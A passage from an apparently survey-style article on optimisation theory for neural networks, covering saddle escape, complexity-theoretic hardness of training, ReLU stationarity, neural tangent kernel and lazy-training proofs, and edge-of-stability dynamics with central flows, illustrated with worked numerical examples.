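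The run has to converge to something. Lee and colleagues offer a sufficient condition that includes the loss growing without limit as the parameters do, and they expect this to hold in most machine learning applications because the function is usually a loss. The two-weight network is a counterexample: (w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero all along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, however large one of the weights becomes. Other arguments can establish convergence in such cases, but they need the parameters to stay bounded. (Some losses have no finite minimum at all, which matters in a later section.)

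The theorem also requires the saddles to be strict, meaning that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there. With two weights, the saddle at the origin is strict because the loss curves downward along w₁ = w₂. With three weights, the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² and every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the theorem does not apply there, even though the loss still falls in some directions. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent on linear networks converges to a stationary point from every start in a given set, and that for almost all of those starts the point is not a strict saddle. The result does not rule out convergence to non-strict saddles like the one in the three-weight example.

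### The time it takes to escape

Gradient descent escapes a saddle slowly if it starts very close to the line that leads into the saddle, but a random start is rarely that close. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a loss on which descent itself moves the parameters that close. The loss has d parameters, and descent passes d saddles in turn before it reaches a minimum. As descent escapes one saddle along one coordinate, it shrinks the coordinates along which it will have to escape later saddles, so it comes closer to each saddle than to the one before.

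The time needed to escape each successive saddle point grows quickly, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the waiting coordinates start at 1 and halve at every step, while the escaping coordinate grows by half, as on x² − y² with η = ¼. If the first escape takes 10 steps, the second takes about 17, the third 46, the fourth 125 and the twentieth about a billion.

Du and colleagues proved that descent from a uniformly random start in a cube, with any step size up to 1/β, stays well away from every minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. A similar result holds for Gaussian starts. The bounds on the loss's values, its smoothness constant and the rate of change of its Hessian all grow only polynomially with d, so the loss is not extremely steep. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a different construction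 in which two parameters are enough for exponential delay. These results refute any general guarantee that descent escapes saddles quickly, but they do not show that the losses of real networks contain such sequences of saddles.

Adding a little noise solves the problem. In the simplified calculation, a random kick that resets the next coordinate to about one thousandth lets descent leave each saddle in about 17 steps, regardless of what happened earlier. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analysed adds such a kick when the gradient is small and no kick has occurred recently. If the loss then fails to fall by a set amount within a set number of steps, the algorithm stops and outputs the point it had reached before the kick. The proof shows that the starting points from which descent gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, which a random kick is very unlikely to hit.

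The returned point has a gradient norm of at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√(ρε), where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the algorithm may therefore stop at a saddle whose downward curvature is at most 0.1. The number of steps matches the basic bound up to logarithmic factors, which Jin and colleagues describe as escaping saddles "almost for free". These factors include the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of parameters, which is about 180,000 for a billion parameters. Actual runs may need far fewer steps, but the bound gives no practical guarantee at that scale.

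The guarantee does not automatically extend to ordinary SGD. Lee and colleagues observe that earlier proofs for stochastic methods required noise with enough variance in every direction, which random batches often don't provide.

### Why finding a stationary point can still be hard

Even recognising a local minimum can be hard. In a 1987 result cited by Fearnley and colleagues, Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard. A fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody expects one. The hard cases include polynomials of degree four whose gradient and Hessian both vanish at the point, so the answer depends only on the fourth-order terms. Finding a local minimum is also impossible in polynomial time in general, unless P = NP.

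Fearnley and colleagues studied the easier problem of finding any point where descent on a bounded region stops. The point may be a saddle, or a point on the boundary where only leaving the region would lower the loss. Such a point always exists, and a computer can quickly check a proposed one.

There are two ways to prove that descent has a stopping point, and each defines a class of search problems. In the class PLS, a solution exists because a sequence of improving moves among finitely many candidates must end. In PPAD, it exists because a path through a finite graph that has a beginning also has an end, which is the idea behind fixed-point theorems. A stopping point of descent fits both descriptions, since no further step improves the loss much and the update leaves the point nearly where it is. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as any problem that belongs to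 both classes, even with two parameters confined to a unit square. They also showed that the intersection of PPAD and PLS equals CLS, a class that Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou had defined for continuous local search and conjectured to be smaller.

This is consistent with the descent lemma's bound on the number of steps, because that bound grows exponentially with the number of digits of precision. With β = 100 and η = 0.01, the example above needs at most 460/ε² steps, so each further decimal digit multiplies the bound by 100. Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if its running time is polynomial in the number of digits. A target of 10⁻²⁰ has only about 20 digits, but the bound for descent is about 5 × 10⁴² steps. Fearnley and colleagues show that descent finishes in polynomial time when the precision and the smoothness constants are moderate. Their hardness result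 applies only when one of these is exponentially extreme.

Training rarely needs twenty digits, so that result is not much of an obstacle in practice. A smoothness constant that grows exponentially with depth, as in the eleven-weight network, is a more relevant concern because it makes the lemma's bound exponential too.

More recent hardness results cover problems closer to machine learning, such as contrastive learning, in which training places similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that finding local optima is PLS-hard and CLS-hard for several contrastive objectives. It also shows that gradient methods need exponential time on some instances, a result that does not depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. These are again worst-case results, and they do not show how often real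 datasets resemble the hard instances.

### Networks with kinks

All the theorems so far assume that the gradient changes gradually. In a network with ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero, the gradient can jump. The simplest example is the function |w|, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so no β limits how fast the gradient changes. With η = 0.1, descent from w = 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The loss stays 0.05 above its minimum, but the gradient norm is 1 at every step, so the size of the gradient no longer shows whether descent is near a minimum.

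Theorists replace the gradient at a kink with a set of slopes. A point is Clarke stationary if some weighted average of the gradients on the pieces around it is zero. Zero is therefore Clarke stationary for both |w| and −|w|, even though it is the maximum of −|w|. Fréchet stationarity is stricter and requires that the function not decrease to first order in any direction, so zero is not Fréchet stationary for −|w|.

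Damek Davis and colleagues proved in 2020 that the stochastic subgradient method, which is SGD with a permitted slope at each kink, reaches Clarke stationary points in the limit. The result covers a very broad class of functions that includes the usual ReLU losses. The step sizes must satisfy conditions like those of Robbins and Monro, and the parameters must stay bounded. Kumar describes the result as convergence to a locally optimal solution, which is too strong, because −|w| has a Clarke stationary point at its maximum, w = 0. The theorem also gives no bound on the number of steps needed.

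For a smooth loss, one gradient computation tests whether a point is stationary, but at a kink the test can be intractable. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) proved that testing for the strict notion is co-NP-hard on the training loss of a shallow network with ReLUs, convolution (the same small filter applied across an image) and max-pooling (keeping the largest of several values). *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) showed that, for functions made of flat pieces, even an approximate test is co-NP-hard for the strict notion and NP-hard for Clarke's.

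Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, asked whether the test becomes manageable when there are few parameters. For functions made of flat pieces with a suitable description, enumerating the pieces takes polynomial time for any fixed number of parameters, but the exponent grows with that number. Ye proved that this growth is essentially unavoidable, even for a family of shallow convolutional networks, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to find fully connected groups in a graph. So training may stop at a kink with no practical way to certify that the point is a local minimum.

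How much kinks affect training speed is less clear. Kumar argues that theorists too often prove rates for smooth losses and then illustrate them on ReLU networks. For convex functions, the standard bound on the steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum grows like 1/ε if the function is smooth and like 1/ε² if it has kinks. At ε = 0.001, the second bound is about a thousand times larger, ignoring constants. Assuming smoothness only near a minimum doesn't help, because the minima of ReLU networks often lie on kinks.

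Kumar's experiments support this less well than the mathematics does. In one, the loss of a single-layer ReLU model falls at every step while a parameter that began between −1 and 1 leaves that range. Gradient descent can do the same on a smooth loss, though Kumar treats this as behaviour it would not show. For example, on the smooth function 50x² − 20xy + 2.5y², whose minimum is at (0, 0), one step from (0.9, 0.99) with η = 0.005 lowers the function from about 25.1 to 6.3 and moves y to 1.06.

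In another experiment, Kumar trained image networks of 11 and 19 layers with ReLUs and again with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. The GELU networks trained faster, and the gap widened with depth. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the statistics of each batch, the training curves became indistinguishable. Since batch normalisation leaves the ReLU kinks in place, the kinks alone can't explain the gap.

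Kumar notes that recent language and image models mostly use GELU, which has no kinks and so brings them closer to the theory's smoothness assumptions. But a loss without kinks can still lack a global smoothness constant, as it does even for the two-weight network.

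## When descent provably reaches the lowest possible training loss

The strongest form of the third claim is that training ends at the lowest training loss the network can reach. No fast algorithm can find that loss for every network and dataset unless P = NP, so the proofs that descent reaches it cover only restricted cases, mostly very large networks.

### Hard datasets for a network with three units

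In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds let a three-unit network fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem. The network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs one of two values.

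The proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into training examples. The puzzle gives some items and some groups of items, and asks for a division of the items into two parts such that neither part contains a whole group. With items 1, 2 and 3 and groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one solution puts item 2 in one part and items 1 and 3 in the other. The training examples are:

- the input of all zeros, with the answer +
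- for each item, the input with a single 1 in that item's position, with the answer −
- for each group, the input with a 1 in the position of each member, with the answer +

A hidden unit cuts off the inputs whose weighted sum falls below its threshold. Six further examples, which use three extra input positions, ensure that the network answers + only when neither hidden unit cuts the input off. At least one hidden unit must then cut off each single-item input, so the two units divide the items into two parts. Neither unit may cut off the all-zeros input, whose sum is 0, so neither threshold is above zero. If one unit cut off every member of a group, the members' sums would add up to a total that is also below the threshold, so the unit would cut off the group's input too, which needs the answer +. Any weights that fit the examples therefore solve the puzzle.

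A solution to the puzzle also gives weights. In the example, the unit for items 1 and 3 has weights −1, 3 and −1 and a threshold of −½. Items 1 and 3 each have a sum of −1, which is below the threshold, while both groups have a sum of 2, which is above it.

Gradient descent cannot train threshold units directly because their slope is zero almost everywhere, but later hardness proofs cover units it can train. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) credits Jones with the first hardness result for continuous units, which applies to a network with two sigmoid hidden units. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that even approximately minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is NP-hard. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues showed in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) that with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two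 outputs, exact training is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial with integer coefficients has a real root. Most complexity theorists believe this is harder than any NP-complete problem. On some datasets of whole numbers, every perfect fit needs irrational weights.

These results all concern the worst case and depend on the network being small for its data. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than examples can always fit them exactly, provided no input appears with two different answers. Blum and Rivest had already found a case where a larger network makes training easy. Training is still NP-complete for a variant of their network whose output unit outputs + when exactly one hidden unit does, but a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any examples that the variant can fit. Linear programming finds this unit's weights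 in polynomial time, and for 100 inputs it needs 5,050 weights and a threshold. However, *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exactly minimising the number of hidden neurons is NP-hard, even with a single input.

### Local minima in small networks

A hard worst case doesn't settle whether descent fails on ordinary problems. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) tested a problem that looks favourable. The network being trained adds up the outputs of k ReLUs. The correct outputs come from a second network of the same form, whose k weight vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the first network can match them perfectly. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the loss is the population loss, so an unlucky sample of data can't affect the result.

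Safran and Shamir proved that the loss has local minima that are not global for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped, then used arithmetic of guaranteed accuracy to check that the gradient was tiny, the Hessian's eigenvalues were all clearly positive and the loss was clearly above zero. A Taylor expansion shows that a true local minimum must lie very close to such a point. In the minimum they found for k = 6, five neurons nearly match five of the target's neurons, and the remaining neuron points largely away from the sixth.

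Descent often ends in these minima when the network is large. Out of 1,000 random starts for each k, 0.3 per cent did so at k = 6, 34.6 per cent at k = 10 and 94 per cent at k = 20. Even then, descent removed nearly all of the error. The loss in these minima averaged 0.025 at k = 6, about 2 per cent of the loss from always predicting the average answer, and 0.033 at k = 20, about 1 per cent.

Giving the trained network one more neuron than the target reduced the share of trapped runs from 94 to 49.1 per cent for networks of 20 neurons. With two or more extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no trapped runs at any size up to 20, although they did not prove that bad minima were absent.

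*An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning* (Golikov, 2019) presents a 1995 theorem by Yu and Chen about networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and squared loss. If the layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and the inputs are all different, every local minimum has zero loss. This is because training the second layer with the first held fixed is linear regression on the hidden units' outputs. For almost every first layer, these outputs are varied enough to fit any targets exactly, so descent on the second layer alone would reach zero loss. The proof does not carry over to ReLUs, which can switch off and leave a smaller network, and it does not show that descent reaches a local minimum.

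### How the prediction errors shrink

Theorists can avoid the question of local minima in very wide networks by following the predictions during training instead of the parameters. Let uᵢ be the prediction for example i, yᵢ the right answer and rᵢ = uᵢ − yᵢ the error. The loss is L = ½Σrᵢ², which differs from the average squared error only by a constant factor. To leave step sizes aside for now, let the parameters move continuously, with dw/dt = −∇L(w).

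1. The gradient of the loss is Σⱼ rⱼ∇uⱼ, so dw/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇uⱼ.
2. The prediction uᵢ changes at the rate ⟨∇uᵢ, dw/dt⟩ = −Σⱼ ⟨∇uᵢ, ∇uⱼ⟩rⱼ.
3. Let H be the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ = ⟨∇uᵢ, ∇uⱼ⟩. The right answers do not change, so dr/dt = −Hr.
4. The squared error therefore changes at the rate −2rᵀHr. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays at or above λ, this is at most −2λ‖r‖².
5. It follows that ‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−2λt)‖r(0)‖².

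H is the neural tangent kernel matrix, and its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how strongly an error on example j changes the prediction for example i. With λ = 0.1, the squared error falls to a millionth of its initial value by t = ln(10⁶)/0.2 ≈ 69.

The first three steps hold for any differentiable model, including models that cannot fit their data. For the straight line from the first section, Hᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ + 1. This 4 by 4 matrix has rank 2, because the line has only two parameters, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and the bound does not guarantee any progress. No line passes through all four points, and the best one has an average squared error of 0.375. λ can be positive only if the model has at least as many parameters as predictions to fit. Even then, H changes as the parameters change, and λ could fall to zero before the errors do.

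### Why width keeps the matrix nearly fixed

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) proves that λ stays positive in a wide enough network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs. The network's output is (1/√m)Σ aᵣ·ReLU(wᵣ·x). The weights wᵣ are initially drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each aᵣ is randomly 1 or −1. In the main theorem, training changes only the weights wᵣ, but a similar theorem covers training both layers.

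In this network, Hᵢⱼ equals xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active (give a non-zero output) on both examples. H can therefore change only when neurons switch on or off for some example. At the start, by the law of large numbers, each fraction is close to the probability that a random neuron is active on both examples. Du and colleagues write λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by replacing the fractions in H with these probabilities, and prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

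Few neurons switch during training. The factor 1/√m makes the gradient for each neuron small, so the total distance each one moves is proportional to 1/√m. The network's output can still change substantially, because it adds up the effects of all m movements, each weighted by 1/√m. For an input x of length one, wᵣ·x starts as a standard Gaussian. A neuron that moves by at most R can switch for that input only if wᵣ·x starts within R of zero, which has a probability of at most about 0.8R. If no neuron moves by more than 0.01, on average at most 0.8 per cent of them can switch for any one example.

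Du and colleagues must prove together that the neurons stay close to their starting points and that the errors shrink quickly, because each claim depends on the other. They choose the width so that R′, the furthest a neuron can move while the errors shrink quickly, is smaller than R, the distance some neuron must move before λ can fall below λ₀/2. Suppose λ did fall below λ₀/2 at some moment. Until then the errors would have been shrinking quickly, so no neuron could have moved further than R′. But some neuron must have moved at least R for λ to fall that far, which is a contradiction. So λ stays at or above λ₀/2, and the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).

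### How wide the network must be

Up to constant factors, R is δλ₀/n² and R′ is √n‖r(0)‖/(√m·λ₀), where n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The initial squared error ‖r(0)‖² is at most about n/δ. The condition R′ < R then gives

m ≥ C·n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

for some constant C. At n = 1,000 the factor n⁶ is already 10¹⁸. For inputs of length one, λ₀ is at most ½, so λ₀⁻⁴ adds a factor of at least 16, and a failure probability of 10 per cent adds a factor of 1,000.

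The condition on parallel inputs is mild in theory, but near-duplicate inputs, which are common in real datasets, can make λ₀⁻⁴ very large. If two inputs are one hundredth of a radian apart, λ₀ is at most about 0.0016, and λ₀⁻⁴ is more than 10¹¹.

For gradient descent with discrete steps, the theorem requires a step size η of order λ₀/n², and each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1 − ηλ₀/2. If η = λ₀/n², with n = 1,000 and λ₀ = 0.1, reducing the bound by a factor of a million takes about 2.8 billion steps.

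Du and colleagues expected sharper probability estimates to reduce the required width. Their proof bounds the change in H by adding up the changes in all n² entries, and allows for that sum to be much larger than its average. A sharper estimate shows that every entry's change is close to its average. The norm of the change is then at most n times the change in a typical entry, so R can be about n times as large and n⁶ becomes roughly n⁴, ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 examples, that factor is still 10¹². *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends this type of proof to networks with more layers.

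Networks of ordinary size fit their training data without meeting any of these conditions. Golikov trained a small convolutional network on 4,000 photographs at several widths. SGD classified all the training images correctly, and the wider versions needed fewer iterations. For 4,000 examples, the n⁶ in the theorem's width requirement is about 4 × 10²¹. Du and colleagues trained their own network on 1,000 random inputs with random answers, at widths far below those the theorem requires. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to operate at moderate widths, and the enormous width requirement comes from the bounds used in the proof.

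### A condition on the gradient, and linear networks

The tangent-kernel proof establishes a special case of an older condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μ(L(w) − L*), for some μ > 0.

Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only at the lowest loss, L*. By the descent lemma, a step with η ≤ 1/β lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², which the condition makes at least ημ(L − L*). Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss, L − L*, by at most 1 − ημ. With η = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, this factor is 0.999, and about 13,800 steps reduce the excess loss by a factor of a million. For the wide network, ‖∇L‖² = rᵀHr ≥ 2λL, so the condition holds with μ = λ as long as the eigenvalue bound holds.

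The loss need not be convex, and the inequality need only hold along the path that training takes. The two-weight network from earlier sections, with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², has ½‖∇L‖² = 2(w₁² + w₂²)L. No fixed positive μ satisfies the inequality near the saddle at the origin. But under continuous descent, w₁² − w₂² never changes. A run that starts at (2, 1) keeps this difference at 3, so w₁² + w₂² is at least 3 throughout and the inequality holds with μ = 6. A run that starts at (1, −1) keeps the difference at 0 and converges to the saddle.

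This network is a small example of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no non-linear rule between them. Golikov reports a proof by Lu and Kawaguchi that, with squared loss and sufficiently varied data, every local minimum of such a network is global. Descent can still end at a saddle. For example, suppose a network with three weights, all starting at 1, should learn to multiply its input by −1. The weights stay equal as they shrink, and with small steps they approach zero without crossing it. When all three weights are zero, the gradient is also zero and the loss is 1.

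Sanjeev Arora, Nadav Cohen, Noah Golowich and Wei Hu proved in 2018 that gradient descent on deep linear networks reaches the global minimum at a geometric rate under three conditions. No hidden layer may be narrower than both the input and the output. Neighbouring layers must start approximately balanced, which in the two-weight network means that w₁² and w₂² are nearly equal. The initial loss must also be lower than the loss of any network whose overall matrix lacks full rank. With one number in and one number out, the only such matrix is zero, which has a loss of 1 in both examples above. The run from (1, −1) and the run with three weights both start with a loss of 4, so the theorem does not cover either run.

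### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) accept the proofs for wide networks but doubt that these proofs explain why trained networks work well. They call training lazy when the network behaves throughout like its linearisation, which replaces the network's output with its tangent at the starting parameters. The linearised model can reweight the features provided by the random starting parameters, but it cannot learn new ones.

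Even a model with one parameter can train lazily. Take the model α(w² − 1), which starts at w = 1 and is trained to output 1. With α = 1, w must grow to about 1.41, which raises the slope of w² − 1 by 41 per cent. With α = 100, w only has to reach about 1.005, and the slope changes by half a per cent, so the model is almost linear throughout training. Chizat and colleagues prove that multiplying nearly any differentiable model by a large enough factor has this effect, provided its output starts at zero. In the wide network, the factor 1/√m produces the same effect as m grows.

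Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and lazy training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network classified 89.7 per cent of test images correctly with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent when scaled to be lazy. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. On the training images, the lazy networks reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent, while the ordinary ones exceeded 99 per cent. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning of the linearised model, which in terms of the proof above means that some eigenvalues of H are relatively very small. If λ were 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.1, the t of 69 would become 69 million. Training that is guaranteed to reach zero loss in the limit can therefore still be far from it after a run of practical length.

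These experiments do not show that every linearised network performs badly. Chizat and colleagues cite a report of 77.4 per cent test accuracy for one with a specially designed architecture, and they leave open whether others could compete with ordinary training. They do not deny that sufficiently wide networks become lazy under the standard random start, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

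When a lazy model has too few parameters to fit every answer, training is no longer guaranteed to reach a global minimum. Chizat and colleagues prove that it then converges to a local minimum near the starting point, which may be worse than a solution further away. When they trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on synthetic data, large random initial weights led to such a minimum, whereas small ones allowed the neurons to move and gave a much lower loss.

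Newer work has applied the lazy argument to other losses. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) studies networks that take in data and output the parameters of a probability distribution over unknown quantities. Its lemmas on lazy training assume one hidden layer, a compact set of possible inputs, hidden weights that start as Gaussian random values, and output weights that start at zero. The activation function must have a bounded slope and cannot be a polynomial. The lemmas also assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output stays below a bound that does not depend on the network's width, which is partly an assumption about how training will go. They do not cover transformers, the architecture of most language models, and in the training they describe, the hidden features stay close to their random start.

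### Mean-field theory

A different scaling lets the features change however wide the network is. If the output is (1/m)Σ aᵣ·ReLU(wᵣ·x), with 1/m in place of 1/√m, changing the output requires each neuron's weights to move a distance that does not shrink as the network widens. Theorists then describe the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights. As the width m grows, training approaches the mean-field limit, in which this distribution evolves according to a partial differential equation.

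The output is an average over neurons, so it is linear in their distribution. This makes the squared loss convex in the distribution, although it is not convex in the weights. Convexity alone does not guarantee that descent reaches the global optimum, because descent moves neurons gradually and cannot put new ones wherever they would help. According to Chizat and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach shows that descent does reach the global optimum in the limit of infinitely many neurons, if the initial weights are diverse enough. The theorem allows features to change, so the objection to lazy training does not apply to it.

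In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues compared the 1/√m and 1/m scalings on data with 100 inputs, using a three-neuron network to generate the correct outputs. As the trained network grew wider, its test error increased under 1/√m and stayed close to zero under 1/m.

The theorem by Chizat and Bach gives a weaker guarantee, because it concerns infinitely many neurons and bounds neither the width a real network needs nor the training time. Du and colleagues add that its treatment of ReLU networks is only formal. In related work, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen derived the mean-field equation for SGD on the population loss, but Du and colleagues considered it unclear whether that approach could explain why descent minimises the loss on a finite training set.

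## Training at step sizes the theorems exclude

Networks often train with larger steps than the descent lemma allows for the local curvature of the loss, yet their training loss still falls over the long run. The second claim, that the steps improve the objective, is then false for many individual steps, and the lemma can't explain the long-run fall.

### The threshold on a quadratic

The loss ½Sx² has curvature S everywhere. Its gradient is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01:

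- At S = 150 the factor is −0.5. Each step jumps over the minimum but lands half as far away.
- At S = 200 the factor is −1, and x hops between the same two points forever.
- At S = 250 the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps x is about 58 times as far from the minimum as it started.

The threshold is S = 2/η, which is 200 here. On a quadratic with many parameters, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), so gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η.

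For other losses, the Hessian changes from point to point, and its largest eigenvalue at the current parameters is called the sharpness. A quadratic approximates a smooth loss near any point, which suggests that training should work only where the sharpness is below 2/η.

### Training at the threshold

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks during gradient descent on the full training set. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered there while the training loss continued to fall on average. They named this regime the edge of stability. Halving the step size lets the sharpness rise twice as high. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) describe the finding as robust across architectures, datasets and step sizes.

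*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, by Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues, follows one run closely. A vision transformer (a transformer that takes images as input) learns part of CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss and η = 0.01. Its sharpness reaches 200 around step 2,900, and a cycle begins:

1. The sharpness rises past 200.
2. The parameters jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature, and the jumps grow.
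3. The jumps become so large that the training loss rises.
4. The sharpness drops rapidly to below 200.
5. The jumps shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

A quadratic also produces growing jumps and a rising loss, but its curvature never changes, so it can't explain the drop in sharpness. Without that drop, the run would diverge. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reaches 200, and from then on the parameters oscillate in two directions at once.

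### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

In 2023, Damian and colleagues explained the drop by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than the usual analysis. Let w̄ be the point around which the parameters oscillate, u the unit top eigenvector at w̄, and x the current displacement along u, so that w = w̄ + xu.

1. To second order in x, the gradient at w is ∇L(w̄) + xHu + ½x²∇(uᵀHu), where H is the Hessian at w̄. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss.
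2. Since u is the top eigenvector, Hu = Su and uᵀHu = S, where S is the sharpness at w̄. The direction u also changes as w̄ moves, but to first order this does not affect S.
3. The gradient is therefore approximately ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.
4. Gradient descent moves by −η times this sum. The term xSu changes sign with x, which produces the jumps and nearly cancels over two steps. The term ½x²∇S has the same sign on both sides of w̄, so its effects add up.

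Each step thus includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness itself, with step size ½ηx². Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation. Doubling the size of the oscillation quadruples the effect, so the sharpness barely responds at first and then falls fast.

Two parameters are enough for a full cycle. The loss ½yx² − y simplifies an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*. It has a valley along x = 0, where the sharpness is y, and the loss on the valley floor falls as y grows. Descent therefore heads towards greater sharpness. The updates are

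- x ← (1 − ηy)x
- y ← y + η(1 − ½x²)

so y rises while |x| is below about 1.41 and falls while |x| is above it. With η = 0.01, start at y = 200 and x = 0.1. Over more than 200 steps, y climbs to about 202 while the oscillation in x slowly grows. Once |x| passes 1.41, y turns back. By the time y is down to 200 again, |x| has grown to nearly 4 and the loss has gone from −199 to well over 1,000. Then y falls to about 198, the oscillation dies down and the next climb begins.

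### The central flow

The exact course of these oscillations is hard to predict. With k eigenvalues at the threshold, on the order of k² quantities affect one another, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over the oscillation. The displacement x averages to zero, but x² has a positive average, σ². Averaging the gradient from the expansion above gives an equation for the centre of the oscillation, which they call the central flow:

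dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where one unit of time is one training step. The value of σ² follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value keeps it constant:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖².

In the two-parameter example this gives σ² = 2, so the typical displacement is 1.41, the size at which y neither rises nor falls. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the central flow equals gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. When several eigenvalues of the Hessian are at 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ². It must keep every Hessian eigenvalue at or below 2/η and allow oscillation only in directions where the curvature equals 2/η.

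Substituting σ² into the equation removes the part of ∇L that points along ∇S. If Π∇L denotes what is left, then dw/dt = −ηΠ∇L. The loss changes along the flow at the rate

⟨∇L, dw/dt⟩ = −η‖Π∇L‖²,

which is never positive. A more general version of this proof covers any number of eigenvalues at the threshold. The loss falls at every moment along the flow, though no faster than gradient flow would lower it from the same point, because only part of the gradient is available.

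The measured loss is higher than the loss at the centre because the parameters sit on the walls of the valley. The difference averages ½Sσ², which equals σ²/η when S = 2/η. In the example, the loss at the centre is −200 and the oscillation adds 200, so the measured loss averages about zero. The proof covers only the loss at the centre, and even a smoothed curve of the measured loss can rise if σ² grows. Practitioners can approximate the loss at the centre by evaluating the network at a running average of its weights, or after lowering the step size.

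The second claim therefore holds for the averaged parameters if training follows the central flow. The third claim can fail, because the central flow can stop where the gradient isn't zero. In the example it stops at x = 0, y = 200, where the loss still slopes downward in y, because increasing y further would push the sharpness past the threshold. With η = 0.005 it would continue to y = 400 and a loss of −400, so the step size affects which points training can reach as well as how fast it reaches them.

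The gradient norm is also a poor measure of progress in this regime. In the example, the gradient has length about 283 at x = 1.41 and y = 200, but length 1 on the valley floor. In the vision transformer run, the squared gradient norm was much larger at the actual parameters than along the central flow.

### How well training follows the flow

In that run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow once the sharpness reached 200. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve, for this network and for other architectures. These tests are demanding because the prediction has to match the path of the parameters over thousands of steps.

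They are still experiments, and the derivation is informal. It assumes that the oscillation is fast relative to everything else, and it takes σ² from observed behaviour. Damian and colleagues had proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions, gradient descent at the edge follows a path confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, but their analysis covers only a single eigenvalue at the threshold.

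The central flow becomes less accurate as the step size grows. Large spikes in the loss can make it inaccurate, and on some problems the neglected higher-order terms cause errors that accumulate. Both kinds of error are more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, than with squared error.

The theory also does not explain why training raises the sharpness to 2/η, only what happens once it gets there. *Rod Flow* lists this among the open questions too. The earlier, stable part of training is also partly unexplained. Gradient descent stays close to gradient flow during this part, but the known bounds on the distance between them grow exponentially with time and are far too large.

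### Newer models of the oscillation

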